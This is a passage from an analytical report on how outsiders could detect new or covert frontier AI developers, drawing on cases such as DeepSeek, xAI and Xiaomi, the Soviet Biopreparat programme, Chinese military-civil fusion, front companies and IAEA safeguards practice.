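The chips were a much better clue. DeepSeek began with 10,000 Nvidia A100s, according to UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, and by mid-2023 the Chinese press was describing High-Flyer as the only company outside the technology giants with that many. An A100 running at 40% of its theoretical peak performs about 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them would perform about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day. At that rate, they would reach Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used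 to train GPT-4 in six and a half months, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 in one month. Anyone who believed the press reports could therefore have calculated in 2023 that the hedge fund High-Flyer had the hardware for a frontier model.

Other details in the Chinese press were less useful. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* cites 2023 profiles that described DeepSeek's pursuit of artificial general intelligence and its "massive" office of 1,950 square metres in Beijing's technology district. At ten square metres a person, that office would hold about 200 people. DeepSeek's first paper listed 86 authors, so the office had more than enough room for them, but many ordinary software companies have offices as large. The article also suggests that analysts could have started from Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, because the city offers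 AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards computing. Hangzhou has so many technology companies, however, that this would have narrowed the search only slightly.

DeepSeek-V2 made the company hard to overlook within the industry. DeepSeek charged about one-seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices. The chief analyst at SemiAnalysis thought the accompanying paper might be the best of the year, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also praised the team. By the end of 2024, ChinaTalk was calling DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". That assessment cannot be hindsight, because ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed ChinaTalk's article on 31 December.

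### What officials and investors noticed

DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. Investors reacted on 27 January, when Nvidia's shares fell 18% and the company lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. This was nearly nine months after DeepSeek-V2 and a month after V3. V3 already ranked fifth at its release among the 87 models counted in Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3*.

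DeepSeek's R1 scored 3.0 points below the best model available, almost the same gap as DeepSeek-V2 eight months earlier, so the company may not have suddenly moved closer to the frontier. Three points did represent less time by 2025, because the leaders were improving much faster. Investors seem to have reacted mainly to the cost. Institutional Investor reports DeepSeek's claim that it had used just $6 million of computing. A Reuters article republished by Fidelity, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, connects the selloff with a free assistant that DeepSeek had launched the week before. Within days, the assistant was the most downloaded app in more than 120 countries.

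Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the new US administration appeared as surprised by DeepSeek as investors were. According to The Washington Times (2025), Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI disclosed that the company had told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. She was describing how DeepSeek's progress had caught people off guard.

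OpenAI's estimate may not have been far wrong. At a rate of 14 points a year, R1 was about two and a half months behind o1, OpenAI's best released model, and about six months behind o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but did not release until April. Each score is uncertain by several points, so these figures could be wrong by a few months. Still, officials who had been told that the lead was four to six months should have expected a rival to produce something like R1 fairly soon, though they may not have expected that rival to be a small Chinese company with a free app.

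### Did US intelligence give a warning?

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece argues that the intelligence agencies probably gave no adequate warning about DeepSeek. Its main evidence is that senior policymakers in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. It acknowledges that outsiders cannot know what the agencies wrote, because much of their work is classified. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also suggests that DeepSeek may have shocked the agencies, but it quotes The Cipher Brief, so it adds no independent evidence.

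Officials might express surprise even after a warning, because they may not have read it or it may have described a capable company without predicting a stock market crash. If, for illustration, officials would express surprise 90% of the time without a warning and 60% of the time with one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Their surprise would then raise the probability that there was no warning from 50% to 60%.

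There is some evidence that parts of the US government knew about DeepSeek. Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024, which shows that they had heard of the company but not that anyone had made an intelligence assessment of it. The stronger evidence is that specialists outside government were writing openly about DeepSeek's models and chips. Institutional Investor concludes that the January 2025 release should not have surprised anyone, since the company had published its research.

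Specialists had not settled how large DeepSeek's project was. DeepSeek acknowledged having 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, while Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that it had at least 50,000 of Nvidia's newer and more powerful Hopper chips. Someone who knew all about DeepSeek's papers could still have badly misjudged its computing power, and therefore what it would build next.

DeepSeek was easy to find, and many people had found it. If US intelligence failed, it probably failed at assessment, by not telling policymakers how capable the company was or why that mattered. Better monitoring of company registries would not have fixed this. The Cipher Brief complains that intelligence analysts need burdensome approval before contacting American companies, because their agencies treat such contact as collection. If so, the agencies could have learned more by calling people who had already read the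 DeepSeek-V2 paper.

### A second surprise in 2026

Intelligence agencies seem to have misjudged the pace of progress again. In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to the American frontier faster than the agencies expected. Axios relied on unnamed officials and did not say what the agencies had predicted, so outsiders cannot measure the error.

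Among Chinese models, Axios singled out GLM-5.2, from Z.ai. The company, also known as Zhipu, was already visible, having cut its prices within a week of DeepSeek-V2's release. Axios cites a ranking that placed GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on the ECI it scored about six points below GPT-5.5 and nearly nine below the leading model. DeepSeek had fallen further behind. Its V4-Pro, from April 2026, was almost 12 points below the leader, or about ten months behind at the recent rate of progress. The January 2025 gap was therefore a poor predictor of DeepSeek's later position.

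Fugu Ultra, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is an orchestrator, a system that passes each task to one of several publicly available models. Sakana claims that it performs as well as Anthropic's Mythos. If that is right, a company can offer frontier capability without training a frontier model, so it does not need to buy enormous amounts of text or recruit people with experience of large training runs. Fugu Ultra alone would not make Sakana a frontier developer by the definition used here, and most of the signals for finding one would not reveal it. But Fugu Ultra depends on other companies' models, and those companies could notice the traffic or cut it off.

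### xAI's registration and filings

Musk registered X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023, with himself as its only director. About two weeks later he signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Anyone who relied on the letter would have underestimated his plans. The registry entry was better evidence, but it did not describe what the company would do.

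Reporters already had reasons to look for a new AI company founded by Musk. In February they had learned that he was trying to recruit Igor Babuschkin, a researcher who had recently left DeepMind. In April came reports that he had bought roughly 10,000 graphics chips for Twitter, which he then owned. Twitter could have used the chips to improve its advertising, and a researcher can join a company for many reasons. But by the time newspapers reported the company's Nevada registration in mid-April, the recruiting, the chips and the registration together made a new AI laboratory very likely. Within days, Musk removed most of the remaining doubt by describing on television his plans for a rival to ChatGPT.

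xAI's first Form D appeared much later, on 5 December 2023, a month after Grok-1. The company was not late in filing. It reported that the first sale had taken place on 29 November, so it met the 15-day deadline easily. It simply had not sold shares to outside investors before then, presumably because Musk could pay for the early work himself. The filing could not have revealed xAI's existence to anyone who followed the news.

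The filing was more helpful for estimating what xAI might do next. The company had sold $134.7 million of shares and hoped to sell $1 billion. Even if renting an H100 cost $4 an hour, the money already raised would pay for about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-2 took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The filing showed, eight months before Grok-2's release, that xAI could afford a model of that size, though it could also have spent the money on salaries or on running Grok-1.

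### Xiaomi, an existing company

Xiaomi had been making phones for more than a decade when it formed a team to work on large models in 2023, so the company registry was useless for detecting the effort. Fundraising was no more useful. In March 2025 Xiaomi sold about $5.5 billion of new shares, enough to pay for several frontier models, but its rapidly growing car business gave investors an obvious other explanation for the sale.

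The hiring signal was clearer but slow to confirm. In December 2024 the Chinese press reported that Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, had offered a salary of around ten million yuan to Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek-V2. She did not publicly confirm that she had joined until November 2025, so for eleven months outsiders could not be sure whether the project's most prominent hire had happened.

Reports of a cluster of about 10,000 graphics chips at Xiaomi appeared at almost the same time as the reports about Luo. A phone company could use such a cluster for voice assistants, photographs and driverless cars, so the chips were weaker evidence of language-model development at Xiaomi than at a hedge fund. The two reports together were stronger evidence, because a car project would have little reason to pay so much for a language-model researcher.

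MiMo-7B, the first open model in Xiaomi's new series, was small, and an observer in April 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the company only wanted an assistant for its phones. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that Xiaomi had used 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train MiMo-V2.5-Pro, about twice as much as DeepSeek used for V3. Xiaomi was open about this work, but it could have hidden the project by keeping the model inside the company and presenting the chips as equipment for its cars.

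### Well-funded companies without a frontier model

Several companies showed stronger signals than DeepSeek but have not released a comparable model. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024, and the company had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab with a group of well-known researchers in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that July. In October 2025 the company released Tinker, a service for fine-tuning other developers' open models.

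Epoch AI's list, which runs to June 2026, includes no model from Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines, but it is too early to call either company a false alarm. The list covers mainly models with published test results, so it could omit a limited preview. Safe Superintelligence announced at the start that it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence, so its absence from the list doesn't show whether its research is going well or badly. Thinking Machines sells to customers, so it has more reason to show what it has built.

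Three older companies did leave the race:

- Inflection, founded in 2022 by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and others, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. It released several large models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff.
- Adept, whose founders included two inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, raised $350 million in March 2023. It released some small models, and in June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and part of its team.
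- Aleph Alpha, a German developer founded in 2019, announced more than $500 million of funding in November 2023. Only about €110 million of it bought shares in the company, while much of the rest was research funding and commitments to buy its services. In 2024 it turned from building its own large models to helping businesses and governments use AI.

Inflection is a poor example of a false alarm because it was training large models. Epoch AI estimates that Inflection-1 took about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly one-twentieth of GPT-4's total. Anyone who flagged Inflection in 2023 was right at the time, and would have been wrong only in expecting it to continue. Adept is a better example because it had famous researchers, ample funding and ambitions for general intelligence, but put most of its work into software that could operate other programs. Aleph Alpha shows that an announced funding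 total can exaggerate how much money a developer has available for training.

### Comparing the signals

Two of the four main developers, Mistral and xAI, raised a large funding round before their first major model, as did all five of the others. Those five were almost certain to show this signal, because they are in the comparison only because their money and famous founders attracted attention. The difference therefore doesn't show that funding makes a company less likely to become a frontier developer. Measuring a false-alarm rate would require listing every AI company founded in, say, 2023, recording which ones raised large sums, and checking years later what each had built.

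The hit rates are slightly more informative, although four developers are too few for a reliable percentage. Looking for prominent hires would have missed DeepSeek, looking for funding would have missed DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and looking for papers would have missed xAI. Apart from hardware, the only sign all four showed was an earlier, weaker model, which appeared two to nine months before the major one. It was also the most informative sign, because outsiders could test the model instead of guessing from a salary or an office lease. But small models are common, and many in Epoch AI's list come from universities and companies that never approached the frontier.

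Reports of chips were the best source of earlier warning. DeepSeek, xAI and Xiaomi each had a reported stock of about 10,000 chips roughly a year or more before the model in the table, and Inflection had announced an even larger cluster. A search for chip stocks would have missed Mistral, which rented its computing. Chips are also not always used for frontier models. AI Frontiers gives the example of a country that stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and a rival that mistakes the stockpile for a race to superintelligence.

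Combinations of signals were better evidence of a new developer than single signals. A hedge fund with 10,000 chips could be using them to improve its trading, and one that talks about general intelligence could be seeking publicity. High-Flyer had the chips, talked about general intelligence and set up a separate company to work on it, which made those explanations much less convincing.

### The developers nobody found

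All nine companies told the public what they were doing. DeepSeek's parent announced its plans, Musk talked about his on television, and Mistral's founders gave interviews about their funding. A covert programme would do none of these things, and an undiscovered one cannot appear in a sample of known developers. The sample therefore has a survivorship bias towards visible developers.

Studying only known developers can make detection look much better than it is. Suppose ten organisations began developing frontier AI in the same year, seven openly and three in secret. If the seven all left clear traces and nobody learned of the other three, a later study would report a detection rate of 100%. The true rate would be 70%, and the rate for covert programmes would be zero. Adding more famous start-ups to the sample would not reveal the mistake.

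The lead times have a similar bias because they end when a developer releases its model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. A government worried about what such a model could do would have had seven months less warning than the measured lead time.

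## Programmes hidden behind state bodies, front companies and civilian firms

A government can hide an AI project while letting outsiders see the building, the staff and some of the purchases, if it gives them a false explanation. A state body can pay for the work from its own budget, a front company can buy things for someone else, or a civilian firm can do military work alongside its ordinary business.

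| Arrangement | What it weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| State body | Funding rounds, company filings, data purchases | Movement of specialists, orders from outside suppliers |
| Front company | The link between the buyer and the user | Shipments, addresses, directors, suppliers shared with known users |
| Civilian firm | The difference between commercial and military work | The firm's size and staff, any contracts that the military publishes |

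In all three, some people know what the project is really for.

A state programme's money appears, if at all, as part of a larger total. The US government publishes what it spends each year on its National Intelligence Program, $76.5 billion in the 2024 financial year, but classifies nearly all of the breakdown. The $2.4 billion AI project imagined earlier would be about 3% of that total, which could pass for ordinary growth. People who oversee spending may still notice the money. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to stop asking, without learning that the plant, Hanford, would make plutonium for the atomic bomb.

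### Biopreparat

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons but has no inspection system. The next year it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, as cover for a military programme, according to a 2001 obituary in The Guardian. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, puts Biopreparat's staff at about 40,000, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers.

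Biopreparat hired openly. In 1974 the Soviet defence ministry offered the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and the chance to recruit 400 of the best researchers. He believed he was building a centre for basic research, and learned its real purpose only once it was running. An outsider could have counted his recruits exactly and still believed the laboratory was for basic research.

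The organisation gave employees different accounts of the work depending on their clearance. The first described civilian research, which did make up about 15% of the work, and the second described defence against germ weapons. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the programme was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance. Others may have guessed, and Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, thought only an infant could have failed to understand what the work was for.

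Western governments had some warning in 1979, when an accident at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed people living nearby. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. But *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), quotes the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who call Western intelligence from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" and think it was only a little better in the 1980s. When Pasechnik defected in October 1989, he described an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. Alibek defected in 1992 and added more detail.

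A defector's account led analysts to revise their estimate, but the Soviet government denied everything when the United States and Britain protested privately in May 1990. When Alibek delivered the denial to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, Karpov reportedly said he knew none of it was true. Western officials visited some of the sites in 1991, and their hosts continued to lie about what the visitors were seeing. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in April 1992, two and a half years after Pasechnik's defection. By 2012 Russia again officially denied that an offensive programme had existed.

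### The secret project in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a more recent case, a secret laboratory in Shenzhen where former engineers of the Dutch company ASML had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Such machines use light to etch the circuits of the most advanced chips, including those used for AI, and only ASML sells them. The team finished the prototype in early 2025. It produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

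Reuters relied mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, whom outsiders cannot question. One described a veteran ASML engineer who received an identification card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. The other independently confirmed that recruits had false cards. The Chinese authorities and Huawei, the electronics company that Reuters says coordinates the wider effort, did not respond to questions.

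If the account is right, a search for known engineers at the laboratory would have failed because they used aliases. Looking for departures would not have worked well either, because some of the team had recently retired, which gave them an ordinary reason to leave. European privacy laws also limit how far ASML can track former employees. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quotes a China specialist who suggested that the case was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities, but it is hard to see how they could have watched every retired engineer.

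Other traces stayed public. Government documents listed signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000) for chip experts returning from abroad. In March 2025 a state optics institute that contributed to the prototype advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. A team under Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, filed eight lithography patents in 18 months. An analyst could have concluded from these traces that China was working hard on lithography, which was already widely known, but not that there was already a working prototype in Shenzhen.

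Even specialists might have doubted it. In April 2025, after the team had reportedly finished, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still prove right about a commercial machine, since ASML itself took from 2001 to 2019 to get from a working prototype to commercially available chips.

### When a civilian company works for the army

Many of the Chinese military's AI suppliers are civilian companies, unlike Biopreparat, which only pretended to be civilian. China's policy of *military-civil fusion* joins civilian and defence research and industry. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of his defence policy. A company that sells speech recognition to hospitals and to the army will hire the same engineers for both, so its hiring, fundraising and data purchases have a true and innocent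 explanation.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its contracts. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract, and looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Of these, 243 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that report no state ownership. Two thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

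The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. State-owned companies still received most of the money, $242.9 million compared with the vendors' $100.8 million, and their average contract was more than four times as large. Civilian universities also took part. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 AI-related defence contracts in the two years, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a system to link weapons and sensors at sea.

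The classification depends on what companies disclose about themselves. iFlytek Digital, the vendor with the most contracts, belonged to the large speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek sold its shares, reportedly to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek's own executives. An analyst who relied on the ownership record would have treated the two companies as separate, although the same people probably had influence over both.

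A military looking for new suppliers has to tell them what it wants. CSET's follow-up report, *China's Military AI Wish List*, calls the PLA's requests for proposals "strikingly explicit" and suggests that this openness is meant to attract commercial companies. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that carries out a public contract well can gain access to others that the PLA never advertises, so its early work may be easier to see than its later work.

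The contract notices are poor evidence of frontier AI development. The 2,090 that gave a value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, whereas renting the chips to train one of the most powerful models of 2024 would cost about $19 million. Together, those contracts would not pay for a training run the size of Grok 3's. Many were for drones, simulators and data processing. McFaul and colleagues also had no access to classified contracts, where a covert programme would be more likely to appear.

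Known frontier developers also do military work. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A defence contract alone is therefore not a sign of a hidden programme.

### What front companies leave behind

A front company can hide who will use a purchase, but the goods still have to be shipped. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) tested whether public shipping records could expose companies that buy for nuclear weapons programmes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, and C4ADS, which investigates illicit networks, worked together on the project. They used bills of lading, which name the sender and recipient of a shipment and describe its contents. Data companies sell these records in bulk.

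Searching for controlled products was of little use because customs categories are too broad to separate nuclear equipment from ordinary machinery, so the researchers traced links between buyers and suppliers instead. For Pakistan, they began with 55 organisations that the US and Japanese governments had identified as buyers for the nuclear programme. They found the foreign companies that had supplied those organisations, then looked for the suppliers' other Pakistani customers. The search covered 36,000 shipments and produced 3,080 new names.

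During the research, the US Department of Commerce added at least six of these 3,080 entities to its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to those listed. Most of the 3,080 may have bought only ordinary goods from the same suppliers, so analysts still had to rank and investigate them.

A second method used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records and then reconstruct them. The researchers trained it on shipments by companies with no reported link to a country's weapons programmes, so it learned to reconstruct normal trade well. They then ran it on all the shipments and examined those it reconstructed worst. This produced 50 new leads from 4.3 million rows of data, and the Department of Commerce later listed four of those companies.

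One lead was a company about 30 minutes from an enrichment facility. It had no website and no entry in the corporate registries that the researchers checked, but it had imported lathes, heat exchangers, valves and measuring instruments. The available records showed no trade with a known weapons buyer, so the first method would have missed it. The United States later took action against two of its foreign suppliers.

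Four out of 50 is a much higher yield than six out of 3,080, but the two figures measure different things because the 50 were leads chosen for review. Some unlisted companies may also have been buying for weapons programmes. The Department of Commerce may have seen the researchers' work, so its listings may not be fully independent confirmation. Nobody knows how many front companies the model missed, so its hit rate can't be calculated.

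A third model performed better at an easier task, recognising companies already on a list when their names appeared in different forms. It doubled the number of shipments the researchers could connect to known buyers. In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, it flagged 46, and reviewers rejected only two. In Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation*, the physicist Edwin Lyman says the study identifies "certain limited cases" where machine learning is useful. That seems fair, because the tools shortened the search but experts still had to decide what each shipment meant.

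Similar searches would probably work less well for AI. A weapons programme needs some equipment that few suppliers make and few customers buy, so sharing a supplier with a known weapons buyer is informative. A server distributor, by contrast, also sells to banks and universities. Ordinary trade in AI hardware has also been growing and changing quickly, so a model trained on last year's shipments might flag many of this year's innocent shipments as unusual. A developer that rents its chips or buys them from a domestic manufacturer creates no international shipment.

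Front companies are also common in legitimate business. In 2018 the city of Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data centre that Google wanted to build through a company called Sharka LLC. Technology companies use such names to stop landowners from raising prices and competitors from learning their plans. An unfamiliar name on a planning application is therefore weak evidence of a covert programme. The application itself is more useful because it can include the building's location and size, even when the owner is hidden.

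### How many people could talk

Hiding a project takes people to run the front company, issue the false cards and keep the cover story consistent, and any of them may talk. Scher and colleagues add that people working on a secret AI project may also talk because they fear what it could create. But an AI project may need so few people that none of them ever talks.

A simple model helps to compare these views. If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *q* of exposing the project in any year, the chance that at least one does so within *t* years is

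P = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*nt*</sup>

Biopreparat implies a very low *q*. If about 9,000 scientists and engineers worked there for the 16 years before the first major defection, that is 144,000 person-years, or a yearly chance of about 0.0007% per person. This estimate is crude because the staff took years to reach that size, Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, and some informants may remain secret. The table compares this rate with two invented ones over three years.

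| Yearly chance that one person exposes the project | 12 people | 50 people | 9,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0007%, from Biopreparat | 0.03% | 0.1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 14% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 30% | 78% | nearly 100% |

A small project is much less likely to be exposed, but its members' willingness and ability to talk can matter even more than their number. In the bottom row, cutting the staff from 50 to 12 lowers the chance of exposure from 78% to 30%. Keeping all 50 but making each ten times less likely to talk lowers it to 14%.

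A government can influence everyone's decision to talk at once, so these decisions are not really independent. Soviet military scientists who knew about the convention heard that the Americans were violating it too, and that their own job was to defend the motherland. An AI researcher on a covert project would probably hear something similar about a rival state, and might find it convincing. Scher suggests that world leaders publicly declare such work a serious offence even when a superior orders it. He also proposes sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join one. These stings could also make researchers wary of real offers.

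*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that people can blow the whistle without a formal programme, but that a cooperative one makes it easier to arrange regular in-person meetings between researchers and inspectors. It predicts that national intelligence services will remain important, partly because giving spying powers to an international agency would create new risks for its member states.

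How much each informant knows also matters. Pasechnik ran an institute and could describe what it was for. Reuters' sources say that Huawei keeps its chip teams isolated, so a member of one does not know what the others are doing. A dozen researchers training a model together would almost certainly know its purpose. A small AI project therefore has fewer possible informants, but any one of them could probably describe most of it.

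Insiders seem to be the best chance of discovering a project that still needs dozens of specialists, much as they were for Biopreparat. But Biopreparat also shows that discovery can take sixteen years. The argument for small projects will become stronger if AI systems take over the research. Scher expects that a covert developer would then need only computing power, which makes secret data centres the hardest problem for a treaty, even if *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is right that the very largest would be difficult to hide.

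### Decoys, and secrecy that looks like guilt

Governments have also pretended to have secret programmes. In the late 1960s the United States secretly fed the Soviet Union false information about its biological weapons work. The deception continued until about mid-1971, and after President Richard Nixon renounced such weapons in November 1969, it also suggested that the United States had kept a hidden programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", as FAS reports, because it may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Its effect is uncertain. The Politburo papers now available do not mention the false information, and none of the former Soviet scientists the historians interviewed had heard of it.

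A government might exaggerate its AI work for similar reasons, to deter a rival or make it waste money, but this could prompt the rival to speed up. Decoys also make the signal less useful. The hiring pattern in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 16, but if decoys raised its false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%, the ratio would fall to 4. Signals that are cheap to fake are the most exposed, since a government can publish a hundred job adverts for almost nothing but would have to pay for ten thousand working chips.

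The opposite mistake is to treat concealment as proof that there is something to find. Before the 2003 invasion, American analysts inferred from Iraq's behaviour that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. *Misreading Intentions*, a 2006 CIA review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), blamed analysts for failing to consider how the situation looked to the Iraqi government. According to passages quoted in Time, Iraqi leaders seem to have panicked when inspections proved more intrusive than they had expected. They secretly destroyed much of the undeclared material, along with the evidence, which left them unable to prove later that it was gone.

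Iraq's later attempts to be more open were clumsy but genuine, and to analysts they seemed to confirm that it could conceal evidence. Under Bayes' rule, if secrecy raises the estimated probability of a weapons programme, openness has to lower it, at least a little. Almost nothing Iraq did could have changed the minds of analysts who read every response as deception.

Analysts are likely to make the same mistake with AI developers, because commercial secrecy is so common in the industry. Anthropic hid its book scanning and Google hid its name in Midlothian, but neither had a covert programme. Analysts can help guard against this mistake by writing down, before they ask a company or government for access, which answers would make them less suspicious. If they cannot think of any, they will learn nothing from the visit about whether a programme exists unless they happen to find one.

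## How the IAEA combines open sources, trade data and inspection

Inspectors can judge a state's answers more easily if the state has already described its activities in writing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, bases its work on these written accounts, called declarations. Its inspectors compare them with what they find on site, and its analysts compare them with published papers, satellite images and trade records. Of all existing systems, this is the closest to what a treaty verifier would need to use the traces left by AI developers' hiring, funding, data acquisition and publication.

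### From a declaration to an inspection

Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. As NTI explains, the agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control. The state reports how much material it has and where, and inspectors check the figures with a simple balance:

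unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should end it with 110 kg. If inspectors measure 102 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is roughly the amount the agency treats as enough for one bomb.

This method works only for material and sites that the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme while they regularly visited its declared facilities. Member states responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension available since 1997, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). A state that accepts it also reports its uranium mines, its makers of centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten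 years. It must also report research related to the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, which is probably the nearest precedent for a duty to declare AI research. Inspectors can visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice.

Analysts also need to know what undeclared work would look like. The agency's Physical Model, a technical reference, describes each process a state could use to make weapons material and lists the equipment, materials, skills and waste that go with it. It grades these indicators by how specific they are to the process, from strong ones that are rarely present without it to weak ones that have many other causes.

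The agency then collects information to compare with the declaration. In 2023 it acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images, took 600 environmental samples and spent 14,302 days in the field, according to an IAEA summary. It also uses trade data and scientific papers, and has begun to use machine learning to sort through open sources.

An analyst might find a paper that describes an experiment with uranium at a university where the state has declared no uranium. The experiment may have taken place abroad, or the state may have listed the material under another site, so the agency asks the state to explain. If the explanation does not settle the matter, inspectors request access and may swipe surfaces for traces of uranium. If the state refuses access or the samples are inconsistent with its explanation, the director general can report the case to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors,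 which can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council.

Iran shows how much the IAEA depends on access, because satellite images cannot show how much uranium is inside a tunnel. When commercial satellite images showed vehicles at tunnels near Isfahan, the agency asked to go in (IAEA, 2026). But it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict, and by early June it had managed only one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, its director general told the board (IAEA, 2026). The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. That material includes the country's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, according to *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), from the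 Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna.

### How path analysis directs the search

The agency cannot search equally hard for everything, so it uses *acquisition path analysis*. An acquisition path is a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain weapons-usable material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current procedure, in which analysts list a state's plausible paths and estimate how long each would take. Paths of two years or less are near term, those between two and five years are medium term, and longer ones are long term. The agency checks shorter paths, and those that involve more sensitive material, more often and more intensively.

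The times in this table are invented, for a country with a research reactor and stored spent fuel but no plant to extract plutonium.

| Path | Estimated time | Class | Likely checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take weapons-usable fresh fuel from the reactor's store | 1 year | Near term | Frequent inspections, seals and cameras |
| Divert spent fuel and extract plutonium in a secret plant | 3 years | Medium term | Seals on the spent fuel, a search for papers and purchases related to extraction |
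| Mine uranium and enrich it in secret plants | 7 years | Long term | Satellite images, trade data and occasional visits |

Secret plants are the hardest part to estimate because the agency has not seen them. It therefore uses a model of an undeclared plant with standard processing times, which experts from thirteen states and the European Commission helped define. But a state that secretly bought a proven design might need much less time than estimated.

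The agency sets a detection goal for each path, then a target for each step along it. The individual targets need not be high. If inspectors had independent chances of 30%, 40% and 50% of detecting three steps on a path, their chance of detecting at least one would be

1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 79%

This simplified calculation assumes the chances are independent, which they would not be if, say, one trusted official hid all three steps. But it shows how a system can make good use of evidence as weak as a journal article or a customs record.

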